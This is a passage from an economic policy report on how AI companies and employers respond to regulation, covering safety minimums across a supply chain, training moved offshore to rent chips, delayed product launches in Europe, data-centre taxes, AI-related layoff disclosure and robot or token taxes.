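| Downstream company must reach 0.60 | 0.05 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0 |
| Developer must reach 0.50 and downstream company 1.00 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

With an equal revenue split, any minimum between 0.375 and 0.50 that applies only to the downstream company reduces safety. A minimum just above 0.375 cuts safety the most, by nearly a quarter. Below 0.375, the developer earns more by continuing to invest, so the rule changes nothing. Laufer and colleagues find that the harmful range is wider when the developer takes a larger share of the revenue. The effect also persists when the companies renegotiate their shares after learning about the rule.

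A strict rule on the downstream company raises safety but shifts that company's profit to the developer. At a minimum of 0.60, the developer contributes just enough to keep the downstream company in business. *The Economics of AI Supply Chain Regulation* (Qian, Mehra and Liu, 2025) finds a similar transfer in a model of competition policy, where measures that push downstream companies to compete on quality lower their profits and raise the model provider's.

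Regulating both companies can leave both better off. Each would gain if the other invested more in safety, but neither can trust the other's promise to invest, because each earns more by cutting back once the other has invested. A legal minimum for both makes the promises credible. In the last row, safety doubles and each company's profit rises by a third.

These results depend on customers paying for safety, which is more plausible for some products than others. An employer will pay more for a hiring tool that works reliably, but may pay little extra for one that treats rejected applicants fairly. If customers pay nothing for fairness, the developer invests nothing in it even without a rule, so a weak rule cannot make things worse. The model also assumes that companies obey the minimum, but New York City's experience suggests that many may decide a rule doesn't apply to them.

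## Do AI companies move training or withhold products when one place regulates?

A company that can't relabel its product may still avoid a rule by training its models in another country, moving its headquarters, or keeping the product out of the place that regulates it. Each move gets around different rules.

| Type of rule | Train elsewhere | Move the company | Withhold the product |
|---|---|---|---|
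| Duties on AI sold to local customers | Still applies | Still applies | Escapes |
| Tax on local data centres or their electricity | Escapes | Still applies | Still applies |
| Ban on shipping advanced chips into a country | Escapes, if the company can rent chips abroad | Escapes only if the ban ignores who owns the company | Still applies |
| Limits on foreign investment in a country's AI companies | Still applies | May escape | Still applies |

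The EU AI Act is largely a market-based rule, meaning that it applies based on where the customer is, regardless of where the firm or its computers are. A developer that trains a model in Texas and sells it in France has the same duties as one that trains it in Lyon. Yew and colleagues quote an explanatory note in the Act that extends it to companies abroad if they intend people to use the system's output in the EU. An American firm that ranks applicants for a job in Paris would have duties even without a European office. New York's frontier law likewise covers models that developers deploy in the state, so they can't avoid it by training the models in Texas.

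Some customers can move too. According to *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence* (2022), written when the Act was still a draft, households won't leave the EU because a product costs more there, but businesses might buy elsewhere. A chair manufacturer, for example, could move production out of the EU, because the Act covers AI in factory machinery but not the chairs made with it. It could still sell the chairs in Germany, and part of the burden would fall on the workers it left behind.

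### Carbon rules and bank rules

Economists have studied this kind of leakage most closely for carbon pricing. In 2013 California began requiring plants that emit at least 25,000 tonnes of greenhouse gas a year to hold a permit for each tonne. Plants receive some permits free and must buy the rest. Bartram, Hou and Kim (2021), in *Real Effects of Climate Policy*, followed 2,806 industrial plants belonging to 511 listed companies from 2010 to 2015. They compared companies with plants in California to companies without, and separated those that struggled to raise outside money from the rest.

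Companies short of money cut emissions at their Californian plants by 33% relative to plants in other states. But emissions at their plants outside California rose by 29% relative to those of companies with no Californian plants, and their total emissions grew by as much as 21%. The permits cost these companies about as much as a 9% rise in their tax bills, and they moved production from California to similar plants elsewhere that had spare capacity. Companies with easy access to money changed nothing in either place.

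*Searching for carbon leaks in multinational companies* (Dechezleprêtre, Gennaioli and colleagues, 2021) looked for the same effect in Europe's carbon market and didn't find it. The study used the emissions that 1,122 multinationals, 261 of them covered by the market, reported by region from 2007 to 2014. Europe's share of emissions did not fall faster at the covered companies than at the others. The results rule out a leakage rate above 14%, so for every 100 tonnes that companies cut in Europe, they added no more than 14 elsewhere. The covered companies also cut emissions outside Europe, perhaps because they used the same cleaner technology in all their plants.

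The two findings don't necessarily conflict. The European study covers large multinationals, many of which probably resemble the Californian companies that had money and stayed put. It also tracks only shifts inside each company, so it can't detect sales that European companies lost to foreign competitors. Carbon prices differed only modestly between countries in those years. The think tank Bruegel judges that the carbon market's early effects on competitiveness were generally modest.

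*Carbon leakage in emissions trading systems* (Chen, Di Gregorio and Paavola, 2026), a review of 64 studies, is less reassuring. Leakage forecasts from economic models averaged 27% and ranged from below zero to 90%. Studies of what companies actually did found that some moved investment away from the carbon markets in Europe and China, but the evidence on trade and on shifts inside companies was mixed. In one German study that Dechezleprêtre and colleagues cite, the companies that invested abroad were mainly those with little heavy equipment.

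Dechezleprêtre and colleagues also predict that a company will shift emissions abroad if it can swap one site for another more easily than its customers can do without the product. AI training seems to meet this condition better than cement production does, because a developer can deliver a finished model over the internet and, if it rents its computing power, has no factory to abandon. But a developer gains little by moving to avoid a safety duty, which published estimates put at no more than about 1.5% of the cost of one training run for a large model. It has a much stronger reason to move if a rule denies it the chips it needs.

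Bank lending may be a closer comparison, since money crosses borders about as easily as a trained model. *Regulatory Arbitrage and International Bank Flows* (Houston, Lin and Ma, 2012) studied lending by banks from 26 countries to borrowers in 120 countries between 1996 and 2007. Lending from one country to another grew 2.9% a year on average. All else equal, it grew 2.25 percentage points faster to the country with the fewest restrictions on what banks may do than to the country with the most. Banks based in strict countries were also more likely to open branches or subsidiaries in lenient ones. *The Role of Regulatory Arbitrage in U.S. Banks' International Lending Flows* (2015) found the same preference for lenient countries among American banks entering 82 foreign markets.

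These are correlations between countries that differ in many ways, although Houston and colleagues controlled for income, growth prospects and other differences. They also found that light regulation attracted much more lending to countries that protected property and creditors well than to countries that did not. An AI developer looking for a lenient country would probably also want reliable courts and contracts, which would leave it fewer places to go.

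### Chinese developers renting chips abroad

American export controls are the clearest case of regulation causing AI companies to move training. The United States restricts sales of Nvidia's most advanced chips to China, but for years it let Chinese companies rent the same chips in other countries. The Irish Times' *China's tech giants take AI model training offshore to tap Nvidia chips* (2025), a report from the Financial Times, describes Alibaba and ByteDance training their latest models in Southeast Asia. Training there rose steadily after April 2025, when the US restricted the H20, a chip Nvidia designed for the Chinese market. A data-centre operator in Singapore called training offshore "an obvious choice", since companies need the best chips and renting them was legal.

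Tan (2026) reports in *The Geopolitical Debates Over Controlling Cloud Compute* that Tencent agreed to pay a Japanese cloud company $1.2 billion to use 15,000 advanced Nvidia chips, or $80,000 a chip. Chinese customers have reserved much of the new capacity in Southeast Asia on contracts of five to seven years.

Chinese developers bore part of the burden of the export controls, because they had to rent chips and train their models abroad. Data-centre operators in Southeast Asia gained customers, and Nvidia made up for some of its lost sales in China by selling to those operators. The American public received less of the security that the controls were meant to provide, though how much less is uncertain. Tan notes that one Shanghai start-up rented about 2,300 chips in Indonesia, which is enough to adapt a leading model but far too few to train a new one.

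Unlike the developers that left, DeepSeek trained its models in China, using Nvidia chips it had bought before the bans and working with engineers from Huawei, the Chinese chip maker. Chinese law also bars companies from sending private data abroad, so a developer customising a model on a Chinese client's own records has to train it in China.

In 2026 the US government moved to limit remote access to advanced chips overseas. In August an American agency was mapping how Chinese firms rented chips abroad, according to *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips* (Stanciuc, 2026). *Chinese AI Firms Are Rushing to Rent Nvidia Chips Abroad, Reuters Reports* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) summarises a Reuters story of 12 November, based on three unnamed people, about companies hurrying to reserve foreign capacity before the rules changed. Four days later the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and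 Security issued a rule on remote access to overseas data centres, which it said was meant to stop users from getting round chip restrictions by renting, according to *U.S. Rule Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing Abroad* (EconoTimes, 2026).

The rule may itself cause leakage, because Chinese companies that can no longer rent chips abroad would have a reason to rent them in the United States. Tan explained in May that the bureau could attach conditions to chips it allowed companies to export, but had few tools for data centres inside the United States, where Chinese companies could also rent legally. The Remote Access Security Act, which International Business Times' *Chinese AI Firms Rush to Secure Nvidia Computing Power Overseas* (2026) describes as having passed the House, would give the bureau power over rentals in both places. Tan suspects that Chinese companies have preferred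 other countries because American intelligence agencies can watch them more easily in the US.

Tan expects the cost of checking customers to fall mostly on cloud companies, which would have to identify who is behind shell companies and notice when a customer splits one large training run between several sites. That cost would reduce cloud companies' revenue and might lead foreign data centres to use Chinese chips. Ordinary customers in Malaysia or Indonesia would probably bear some of it through higher prices or slower sign-ups, even if they had never trained a large model.

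### Manus moves to Singapore

A company can escape rules that depend on its nationality by moving its headquarters. Manus, a start-up founded in China that sells an AI agent, moved its headquarters to Singapore in 2025 and laid off much of its staff in China. The United States restricts American investment in Chinese AI companies, so leaving probably helped Manus attract American money and customers. Regulation is therefore a likely cause of the move, though not the only one, since Singapore is also a convenient base for selling software worldwide.

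Meta agreed to buy Manus in December 2025. In January 2026 China's commerce ministry said it would review whether the sale complied with Chinese law on technology exports and overseas investment. Manus's move had reduced its exposure to one government's restrictions, but its history in China still gave Beijing grounds to review the sale. The burden of the move fell first on the staff who lost their jobs, and the review then put the owners' payout in doubt.

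Governments can also write rules that follow ownership. A Biden-era export rule, which the Trump administration dropped before it took effect, would have classified companies by the country of their ultimate parent, so a company could not have changed its classification just by relocating. Patel, Nishball and Xie (2025), in *2025 AI Diffusion Export Controls*, point out that the rule would have treated Volvo as Chinese because the Chinese carmaker Geely owns most of it.

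### Products that Europeans get late

A company that wants to avoid a rule on products sold in a market has to stay out of that market, at least for a while. Lancieri, Edelson and Bechtold report in *AI regulation* (2025) that Meta and Apple, citing legal uncertainty, delayed or avoided launching their latest AI models in Europe. According to ITIF's *Foreign Regulations Are Undermining Western AI Competitiveness and Benefiting China*, Microsoft also delayed its AI assistant there because of uncertainty about the Digital Markets Act.

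Apple held back its Apple Intelligence features from European iPhones in 2024 and released them there in spring 2025. It blamed the Digital Markets Act, a competition law for the largest platforms that has nothing to do with AI safety. The AI Act probably did not cause the delay, because its main duties had not yet begun, but it may have added to the general legal uncertainty that companies mention.

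Companies also have a motive to blame regulation, because disappointed users may press politicians to relax it. But complying with the Digital Markets Act seems expensive. According to ITIF, which opposes the law, Meta spent 590,000 engineering hours on it, equivalent to 355 engineers working for a year. At $300,000 per engineer, that would be about $107 million. The Future Society estimated that complying with a draft of the AI Act would cost about €1.4 million per model for the largest models.

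A company can rationally delay a product in Europe even if it never considers leaving. Suppose a new AI feature would earn a phone maker €200 million a year there, and its lawyers need six months to settle whether the feature is legal. Waiting costs the company €100 million. Launching immediately carries a one-in-ten chance of a €1.5 billion fine, which is an expected fine of €150 million, so the company waits. It would keep selling phones there because they earn far more.

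When regulation leads a company to delay a phone feature in Europe, users there bear most of the burden, because few people change phones over one missing feature. If they did, the company would lose more by waiting and would probably launch sooner. Users may also benefit if the delay gives regulators time to make the company fix a real problem. Local competitors that already follow the rules can win customers in the meantime. They gain more when the foreign company stays away permanently, as Google and Meta did when they left China instead of complying with its censorship laws. Chinese users lost access to Google's and Meta's services, and Chinese companies got a large market with less competition.

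### What keeps companies in place

In January 2025, Patel and colleagues concluded from a database of individual data centres that most of the world's AI computing power is in the United States and its close allies, and most of that is in the United States itself. A US export rule, later dropped, would have made large American cloud companies keep at least half of their AI computing power in the country. Patel and colleagues expected all of them to be well above that for years without changing their plans. The largest exception they described was Malaysia, where companies were building about 3 gigawatts of capacity, roughly what Meta had worldwide to serve all its traffic in early 2024.

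A data centre that draws 1 gigawatt uses about as much electricity as a large nuclear reactor produces, and few places can supply that at short notice. Once a company has built one, a new local tax won't make it move the building, but it can affect where the company builds next. A developer that rents its computing power can leave sooner, but only when its contract ends and if another provider has chips to rent.

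A developer that left the United States to escape an American rule would still need the US government's permission to get American chips, because Washington can attach conditions to exports. Pollman's point that laws come bundled with staff, investors and customers applies here too. Staff, customers and export rules therefore give a leading American developer much stronger reasons to stay than a Chinese one, which had lost access to the best chips by staying at home.

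Training is easier to relocate than the rest of the business. Gary Wojtaszek, a director of the data-centre company GDS Holdings, told Asia Times that export controls restrict shipments of chips but not the movement of data or trained models. A company can therefore train in one country and sell in another without moving its staff. It is harder to serve customers from abroad when they want quick answers or when the law requires their data to stay in the country.

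### Would a data-centre tax send building abroad?

Three proposals in Congress would raise taxes on data centres in the United States. All of them depend on where the computers are, so a company could avoid them by building elsewhere. Thomson Reuters describes their terms:

| Proposal | What it would do |
|---|---|
| Senator Mark Warner, S. 5054 (July 2026) | End the immediate tax deduction for the full cost of data-centre equipment |
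| Senator Ron Wyden, white paper (August 2026) | End that deduction and other tax breaks, and tax the gross receipts of operators of US data centres |
| Representative Andrea Salinas, H.R. 10102 (August 2026) | Tax electricity at 1 cent per kilowatt-hour in data centres above 1 megawatt |

The Tax Foundation warns that the Warner and Wyden tax proposals would move investment overseas, because neither reaches data centres outside the United States. Scott Lincicome of the Cato Institute warns that if the country blocks data centres, the business will grow abroad and take jobs and tax revenue with it. But blocking construction is much harsher than taxing it. In the same commentary, Lincicome predicts that companies will build data centres without the subsidies because American demand for AI is so strong. If he is right, ending tax breaks would drive away few projects.

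The size of the taxes matters more than the principle. Tencent's contract gives a rough price for renting advanced chips. If it runs for five years, the rent is $240 million a year. If each of the 15,000 chips draws 2 kilowatts around the clock, including cooling, they would use about 263 million kilowatt-hours a year. In the United States, Salinas's tax on that electricity would be $2.6 million, or 1.1% of the rent.

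Losing the deduction would cost a profitable company somewhat more. If it buys $1 billion of servers and pays the 21% corporate tax rate, deducting the full price at once saves it $210 million in tax that year. Spreading the deduction evenly over five years saves $42 million a year, which is worth about $181 million today at an 8% annual discount rate. The difference is about $29 million, or 2.9% of the price of the servers. The usual tax schedule allows bigger deductions in the early years, so the true cost would be a little lower.

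A developer with no taxable profit gets little from the deduction now, so it would lose little directly from the change. The change could still raise its costs if its cloud provider increased prices in response.

Increases of 1% to 3% seem too small to outweigh access to power, chips and customers for most projects, though they could tip a close decision between sites in Ohio and Ontario, for example. California's experience suggests that companies with little money and spare capacity elsewhere are the most likely to move. Wyden's tax on receipts could have a much larger effect, depending on its rate. A 10% tax would cost far more than the other two measures combined and would give operators a strong reason to serve foreign customers from foreign sites.

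If building moved, construction workers would lose work and towns would lose the taxes they hoped to collect from the new sites. Salinas projects government revenue of $1.76 billion a year, which implies 176 billion taxed kilowatt-hours, or an average draw of about 20 gigawatts. Each gigawatt that operators built abroad instead would reduce that revenue by about $88 million, or 5%, leaving less for the parks and affordable housing that the tax is meant to support.

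### How governments respond when companies leave

Lancieri, Edelson and Bechtold treat AI regulation as a game in which governments and companies take turns. A government decides whether to regulate. If it does, companies choose whether to comply or evade. Evasion here seems to include lawful avoidance. If companies evade, the government can tolerate this or pursue them, for example by extending its law to conduct abroad. A company facing stricter enforcement can then withdraw from the market.

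The United States restricted chip exports, Chinese developers rented chips abroad, and Washington tolerated this until November 2026, when it extended its restrictions to foreign data centres. Those data centres and their customers could now comply or, as Tan fears, switch to Chinese hardware. Each round harms both sides. Tan recalls that when the US extended export controls to the majority-owned subsidiaries of restricted Chinese companies in 2025, China limited exports of rare earths. That put American manufacturers at risk, although they had no part in the dispute over AI.

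Governments also compete to attract companies. Lancieri and colleagues read President Trump's January 2025 order, which rescinded several of his predecessor's AI safety measures, as an invitation to move operations to the United States. They argue that this competition lets companies play governments off against one another, and they say technology companies have already used Ireland's privacy regulator to weaken GDPR enforcement. The people a rule protects can lose out even if no company moves, because a government that fears departures may weaken the rule in advance.

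Lancieri and colleagues describe four possible outcomes of this competition. Countries could keep different rules and accept some arbitrage. They could agree on common rules. One large market could set the standard for everyone, as the EU did when its rule on charging ports led Apple to adopt USB-C worldwide. Or countries could insist on rules so different that companies have to build separate products or leave. Lancieri and colleagues consider a single global regime unlikely for now. They expect countries to guard their independence in areas such as computing infrastructure and training data, and to cooperate in smaller groups where both sides gain.

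Research on carbon markets offers some support for countries regulating together. Chen and colleagues find that each additional 10% of world emissions covered by a carbon market lowers the predicted leakage rate by about 4.7 percentage points, because companies have fewer places to go. These results come from models, not observed behaviour. For AI, which countries joined would matter more than how many. An agreement that included the United States, where most of the computing power is, would leave companies fewer places to move than one between many countries with few data centres.

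Separate national rules are hardest on customers in small countries. Suppose a developer must spend €5 million a year to comply with each country's rules, and earns €60 million a year in Germany and €3 million in Estonia before that cost. It stays in Germany and leaves Estonia. If the two countries shared one set of rules, the developer would pay the €5 million once and serve both.

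## What happens when a rule is triggered by job losses?

Some rules and proposals put the cost of AI on employers that replace workers with it. Ramzanali lists four taxes of this kind: a robot tax, equal tax treatment of labour and capital, a layoff tax and a surcharge for displaced workers. Other measures require employers to report AI layoffs, or to give the people they replace extra notice or pay. Most of these taxes and measures require someone to decide whether AI caused a job loss, and usually only the employer knows.

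### Cutting jobs without reporting it

An employer can cut jobs without laying anyone off. Suppose a company has 1,000 customer-support staff and a fifth of them leave each year. If AI takes over the work and the company stops replacing leavers, it will have 800 staff after one year, 640 after two and 512 after three. Nearly half the jobs will be gone, and the burden will fall on people the company would otherwise have hired, who won't know they were affected.

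An employer that does lay people off can give a reason other than AI. Companies often have several reasons, and one that bought AI tools while its sales were falling can truthfully blame the sales.

A firm can also avoid triggering the rule by buying the work from a supplier. If a bank replaces an outside call centre with a chatbot, the call centre lays off its staff and can report the end of the contract as the cause without mentioning AI.

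Layoffs below a certain size may not need reporting. American employers must give advance notice of mass layoffs under the federal Worker Adjustment and Retraining Notification (WARN) Act and similar state laws. New York's version covers companies with 50 or more employees (SHRM, *New York State Requires Employers to Disclose AI-Related Layoffs*, 2025). A mass layoff there means 250 full-time employees within 30 days, or 25 if they make up at least a third of the site (Gutstein and Uddin, *New York Amends WARN Act to Require Disclosure of AI-Related Layoffs*, 2025). A New York office with 1,000 staff could therefore lay off 240 of them in a month without filing a notice. California's threshold is 50 people, so the same layoffs there would require one.

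### What New York employers reported

In March 2025 New York began asking employers that file a layoff notice to tick a box if "technological innovation or automation" contributed. Those that tick it must name the technology. Over nearly a year the state received more than 750 notices from 162 employers, covering nearly 28,300 workers, according to GovTech's *How many companies in N.Y. have reported replacing employees with AI?*. No employer ticked the box for AI. *These states require companies to admit AI is taking your job* (Giella, 2026), published in December, also reports no employer doing so.

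If AI had caused even 5% of those job losses, the notices should have attributed about 1,400 to it. Employers elsewhere have been more willing to blame AI. According to a count by the outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas, reported by Giella, employers attributed 142,393 American job cuts to AI in the first eleven months of 2026, or 21% of all cuts, up from 54,694 in the same months of 2025.

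The two figures come from different periods and places, and employers have different motives in each. The Challenger count could be too high, since telling investors that AI is the reason for job cuts may make a company look efficient. Employers gain nothing by ticking a box on a government form, and they may fear bad publicity or a later tax on the jobs they have reported.

The form also gives employers room to answer no. National Law Review's *New York WARN Act* (2026) points out that the state changed the form without amending the law, so employers may doubt that the question is compulsory. They may also wonder what counts as automation and whether AI has to be the only cause. Gutstein and Uddin describe the question as mandatory, so even employment lawyers disagree about whether employers must answer it. Michael Goldfarb, an employment lawyer whom Giella interviewed, thinks that without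 clearer guidance "a checkbox is only going to be a checkbox."

### Disclosure laws and bills

California's SB 951, which Governor Newsom signed in September 2026, applies when AI or other automation causes a mass layoff "in whole or in substantial part". The employer must give notice of how many jobs are affected, which tasks it will automate and what type of system will do them (GovBuddy, *SB 951*, 2026). The heading must identify it as a technology displacement notice.

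CalMatters' *SB 951* (2026) shows that earlier versions of the bill would have given displaced workers at larger employers the first chance at other jobs in the company, and would have required employers to give notice when they permanently stopped hiring for a position because of AI. Legislators removed both provisions, leaving only a state study of how AI affects hiring. Littler's *California Amends its WARN Act (Again)* (2026) notes that the size thresholds, the 60-day notice period and the penalties did not change. Displaced workers therefore get more information than before, but no extra time or money.

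The main disclosure measures differ in whether they cover jobs that employers leave unfilled:

| Measure | Status | Covers layoffs? | Covers unfilled jobs? |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York's layoff form | In use since March 2025 | Yes | No |
| Connecticut's CART Act | In force since October 2026 | Yes | No |
| California's SB 951 | Starts in July 2027 | Yes | No, but a study is due by January 2028 |
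| New York's AI Labor Information Act | Passed the legislature; still unsigned in late August 2026 | Yes | Yes |
| AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act | Before Congress | Yes | Yes, according to a House sponsor |

The second New York measure would require publicly traded companies and businesses with more than 50 employees to file yearly reports. According to New York State Senate's *Hinchey, Bronson, Labor Coalition Call for Signing of AI Labor Information Act* (2026), the reports would cover jobs lost and hours cut because of AI, jobs it created, and positions the business chose not to refill. Employers would still decide which of these changes were caused by AI.

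Congress has not passed a law requiring disclosure of AI-related layoffs. Senators Josh Hawley and Mark Warner introduced the AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act in 2025, and a House version followed in June 2026. The bill would require companies and federal agencies to tell the Department of Labor when layoffs were linked to AI. Osmonbekov describes another bipartisan bill, the AI Workforce PREPARE Act, which would improve federal tracking of layoffs in which AI was a substantial factor and study a rapid retraining programme.

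Disclosure takes an employer little more than the time to fill in a form. A rule that makes it pay for each job it cuts would give it a stronger reason to hide the cause or cut jobs another way. Older employment rules provide better evidence of these responses because employers have been subject to them for decades.

### Limits on dismissal

American employers could traditionally dismiss workers for almost any reason, but from the 1970s courts in most states began to make exceptions. Under the implied-contract exception, a court could treat a staff handbook or an employer's past conduct as a promise to dismiss people only for good cause. Autor's *Outsourcing at Will* (2003) compared the growth of temporary employment agencies in states that adopted the exceptions at different times. The agency is a temporary worker's legal employer, so the client company can end an assignment without dismissing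 anyone.

Autor estimates that the courts' new limits on firing workers explained about 20% of the growth in temporary agency work between 1973 and 1995, and added about 500,000 outsourced workers by 2000. Client companies avoided much of the legal risk. Some of the burden fell on people who got temporary work instead of the protected jobs the courts intended.

*The Costs of Wrongful-Discharge Laws* (Autor, Donohue and Schwab, 2006) found that the implied-contract exception to at-will employment reduced state employment rates by 0.8% to 1.7% and had no clear effect on wages. Women and less-educated workers lost most at first, because they changed jobs more often and so depended more on new hiring.

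Requiring firms to compensate workers they dismiss can also lower the pay of new staff. In 1990 Italy extended this kind of requirement to firms with fewer than 15 employees, for unfair dismissals. Leonardi and Pica's *Who Pays for It?* (2013) found that existing employees' wages did not change, but people who moved to a new firm started on lower pay, with young manual workers losing the most. New recruits were more exposed because they still had to bargain for their wages, which are hard to cut once agreed.

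A bill in New York, the "automation displacement protection act", would create a similar duty for AI. According to National Law Review, it would require employers with 50 or more full-time staff in the state to give workers displaced by automation 90 days of continued employment or equivalent pay, or a place on a retraining programme. For someone earning $60,000 a year, 90 days' pay is about $14,800, so replacing 100 such workers would cost nearly $1.5 million. If employers respond as the Italian firms did, they will offer less to new recruits in the occupations most exposed to AI.

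The bill's definition of displacement includes a cut in hours equivalent to 25% of total workforce time within twelve months. An employer could cut hours by 24% one year and 24% of the remainder the next, removing 42% of the work without reaching the threshold. It is unclear from the wording whether the threshold also applies when an employer eliminates whole positions.

The closest older parallel to a charge for replacing a particular kind of worker may be a French tax on layoffs. From 1987 France taxed firms that laid off workers aged 50 or over, and in 1992 it exempted layoffs of those hired after they turned 50. Behaghel, Crépon and Sédillot (2008), in *The Perverse Effects of Partial Employment Protection Reform*, found that after the exemption, unemployed people over 50 became more likely to find work relative to slightly younger ones. The tax had evidently discouraged firms from hiring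 the workers it was meant to protect. Its effect on layoffs was less clear. A tax on replacing workers in jobs that AI can do might likewise make employers reluctant to hire anyone for those jobs.

### Payroll charges that rise after layoffs

Most American states already charge employers for layoffs. They fund unemployment benefits with a payroll tax, and an employer's rate rises when its former staff claim benefits. Florida's top rate is 5.4% of the first $7,000 of each worker's yearly pay, or $378. That is 1.9% of pay for someone earning $20,000, but less than 0.4% for someone earning $100,000.

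*Unemployment Insurance Taxes and Labor Demand* (Johnston, 2021) uses Florida's records for all employers. The state's formula for unemployment insurance tax has points where the rate starts or stops rising with an employer's layoff record. Firms on either side of such a point are otherwise similar, so if the relationship between layoff record and hiring changes suddenly there, the tax is probably the cause. Johnston found that higher rates substantially reduced hiring and employment but did not change wages or layoffs. Rates rise most after a recession, when many people need work, and he estimates that these increases accounted for 12% of unemployment after the Great Recession of 2007–09.

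Guo's *Payroll Tax Incidence* (2024) found a similar result using records that link workers to employers in several states. When states raised these taxes, the most exposed employers hired fewer people, while pay barely changed. Young and low-paid workers lost the most jobs, as one would expect from a tax that takes a larger share of low pay.

These results differ from the standard view that workers pay for payroll taxes through lower wages. The reason is probably that a firm's competitors don't face the same tax increase. An employer whose rate has risen can't cut pay if its staff can earn the old wage elsewhere, so its owners bear part of the cost and people it would have hired bear much of the rest. The workers whose layoffs raised the rate get no additional benefits from the increase.

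Both studies examine what employers did after their rates went up. They don't show that the charge fails to prevent layoffs, because that depends on what employers expect beforehand. Topel's *On Layoffs and Unemployment Insurance* (1983) found that employers lay off more people when they pay for only part of the benefits their laid-off workers receive. A charge for AI layoffs could therefore save some existing jobs and still reduce hiring.

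### Robot taxes in economic theory

A robot tax applies to machines rather than layoffs. Economists model a "robot" as any equipment that does routine work in place of people, so their results can also apply to AI software. The tax makes automation more expensive, so firms keep more routine workers or pay them better. But it also leads firms to produce less efficiently, which is the loss that Diamond and Mirrlees warned about.

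Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2022), in *Should Robots Be Taxed?*, study when the benefit justifies that loss. In their model, people choose an occupation when they are young, and mid-career routine workers can't switch. The government can't tax people according to their occupation, so a robot tax is a useful, if indirect, way to help these workers. The best tax is positive while they are working and falls to zero once they have retired. A permanent tax would encourage some younger people, who can still choose other occupations, to train for routine jobs.

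Other models explain why the best rate is small. A tax's waste grows with the square of its rate, while its benefit to workers grows roughly in proportion. Suppose companies spend $100 billion a year on AI that replaces workers, and a 1% price rise cuts their purchases by 2%. A tax of t percent then wastes about

$10 million × t²

a year. At 3% the waste is $90 million, but at 30% it is $9 billion. If society values the higher wages for routine workers at $60 million a year for each percentage point of tax, the best rate is 3%, because beyond that point each extra percentage point wastes more than $60 million.

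Costinot and Werning's *Robots, Trade, and Luddism* (2023) does this calculation with estimates of how industrial robots affected wages across the American pay scale, and finds a best tax rate of 1% to 3.7%. It also finds that the best rate can fall as automation spreads, even though inequality rises. In the example, if spending on AI grows tenfold and a percentage point of tax still brings $60 million of benefit, the waste at any given tax rate is ten times larger and the best rate drops to 0.3%. If the benefit also grows tenfold, the best rate stays at 3%. Thuemmel's *Optimal Taxation of Robots* (2023) likewise finds that the best robot tax becomes negligible as robots get cheaper.

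Faster AI progress could also strengthen the case for a tax, because more people would be stuck in mid-career at once, which is the problem the tax addresses in the model by Guerreiro and colleagues. If AI could also do the jobs that young people would switch to, the reason for ending the tax after one generation would weaken. None of these models describes an economy in which AI can do nearly all work. In such an economy, a robot tax would be close to a general tax on capital, which Korinek and Lockwood accept only under those conditions.

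### The best recent case for a tax

The strongest argument for taxing automation holds even without a preference for helping the poor. Beraja and Zorzi's *Inefficient Automation* (2025) starts from the facts that displaced workers take time to find new occupations and can't borrow much while they look. Suppose that automating a job costs a worker $30,000 this year and produces a gain of $33,000 next year. At a market interest rate of 5%, that gain is worth about $31,400 today, so the firm goes ahead. A worker who can't borrow might need $1.20 next year to make up for losing a dollar now. To that worker, the gain is worth only $27,500 today, which is less than the $30,000 lost, so the worker would be better off with a delay even if the firm handed over the entire gain.

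Beraja and Zorzi find that firms automate too quickly and that the government should slow them down while workers move to new jobs. They assume that the government can't give displaced workers enough money directly. If it could, paying them would be better than delaying automation that lowers costs.

Another argument is that the tax system already pushes employers towards machines. In *Does the US Tax Code Favor Automation?* (2020), Acemoglu, Manera and Restrepo estimate that the United States taxes labour at more than 25% and equipment and software at about 5%. In Chicago Booth Review's *How Taxing AI Could Save Jobs* (2026), the economist Raghuram Rajan points out that American firms pay social security contributions for each worker but not for AI. He proposes a tax on the tokens firms use, starting low and rising with experience. Firms that adopt AI because it makes them more productive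 can cut prices, sell more and hire, but these gains are weaker if they adopt it mainly to save tax.

A token tax would have to be high to remove that bias fully. In the earlier example, where $10,000 of tokens do the work of someone paid $60,000, the tax would have to be about 46% to cancel the employer's payroll-tax saving. That is more than ten times Costinot and Werning's highest rate. A hospital that bought AI to help its nurses would also pay the tax, even though it had replaced nobody. Cutting payroll taxes would remove the bias without taxing uses like this, but the government would need to replace the lost revenue.

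Rajan would also reward employers for keeping people in work. A firm that paid for extra training would earn a tax credit and could use a third of it each year that the worker stayed employed, even at another company. A $3,000 credit would thus be worth up to $1,000 a year for three years. A firm would gain little by relabelling a layoff, because the credit depends on whether the person has a job. But firms would have a reason to train the people most likely to stay employed anyway, leaving out those who need the help most.

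### The firm's own layoffs or the national unemployment rate

If an employer's own job cuts trigger a charge, the employer can avoid it by not replacing people who leave or by using contractors. But it has almost no control over the national unemployment rate, which sets the tax rates in H.R. 10044. In a labour force of about 170 million, a company that cuts 1,000 jobs adds at most 0.0006 percentage points to the rate. The national rate also includes some people whom company forms miss, such as a school-leaver who can't find a first job or a call-centre worker whose employer lost its contract to a chatbot, as long as they are looking for work.

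A rule triggered by national job losses doesn't charge a company more for cutting its own jobs. Suppose an economy has 100 equal employers, and each job cut costs the public $10,000 in support for the worker.

| Trigger | Cost to the employer of cutting one of its own jobs | Cost to the employer when another employer cuts a job |
|---|---|---|
| Each employer's own layoffs | $10,000 | $0 |
| Total job losses, with the cost shared equally | $100 | $100 |

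An employer that saves $6,000 by cutting a job will keep the worker under the first trigger and cut the job under the second. When all 100 employers cut one job each, each saves $6,000 and pays $10,000, so all are worse off, but none can prevent this by holding back alone. In a real economy with millions of employers, each company's share of the cost of its own cuts is almost nothing.

A rule triggered by national job losses works as insurance. It raises money when many people are out of work, but it doesn't discourage any particular company from replacing its staff. Charging each firm for its own layoffs discourages layoffs, but it also reduces hiring and increases avoidance.

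Layoff-related charges and the rates in H.R. 10044 can both raise costs at a bad time. Johnston found that such charges held back hiring after a recession, and H.R. 10044's rates would rise in a recession whatever its cause. A delay or a cap on the rate would soften this, but displaced workers would then get less money when they most needed it.

The two triggers also put the cost on different employers. Under a layoff charge, an insurer that replaced its claims staff with AI would pay the charge. H.R. 10044 instead taxes AI companies, which would pass part of the cost to all their customers. If insurers' layoffs pushed up the national rate, a hospital that had kept all its nurses would pay more for its AI too.

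## Which rule designs hold up when firms restructure?

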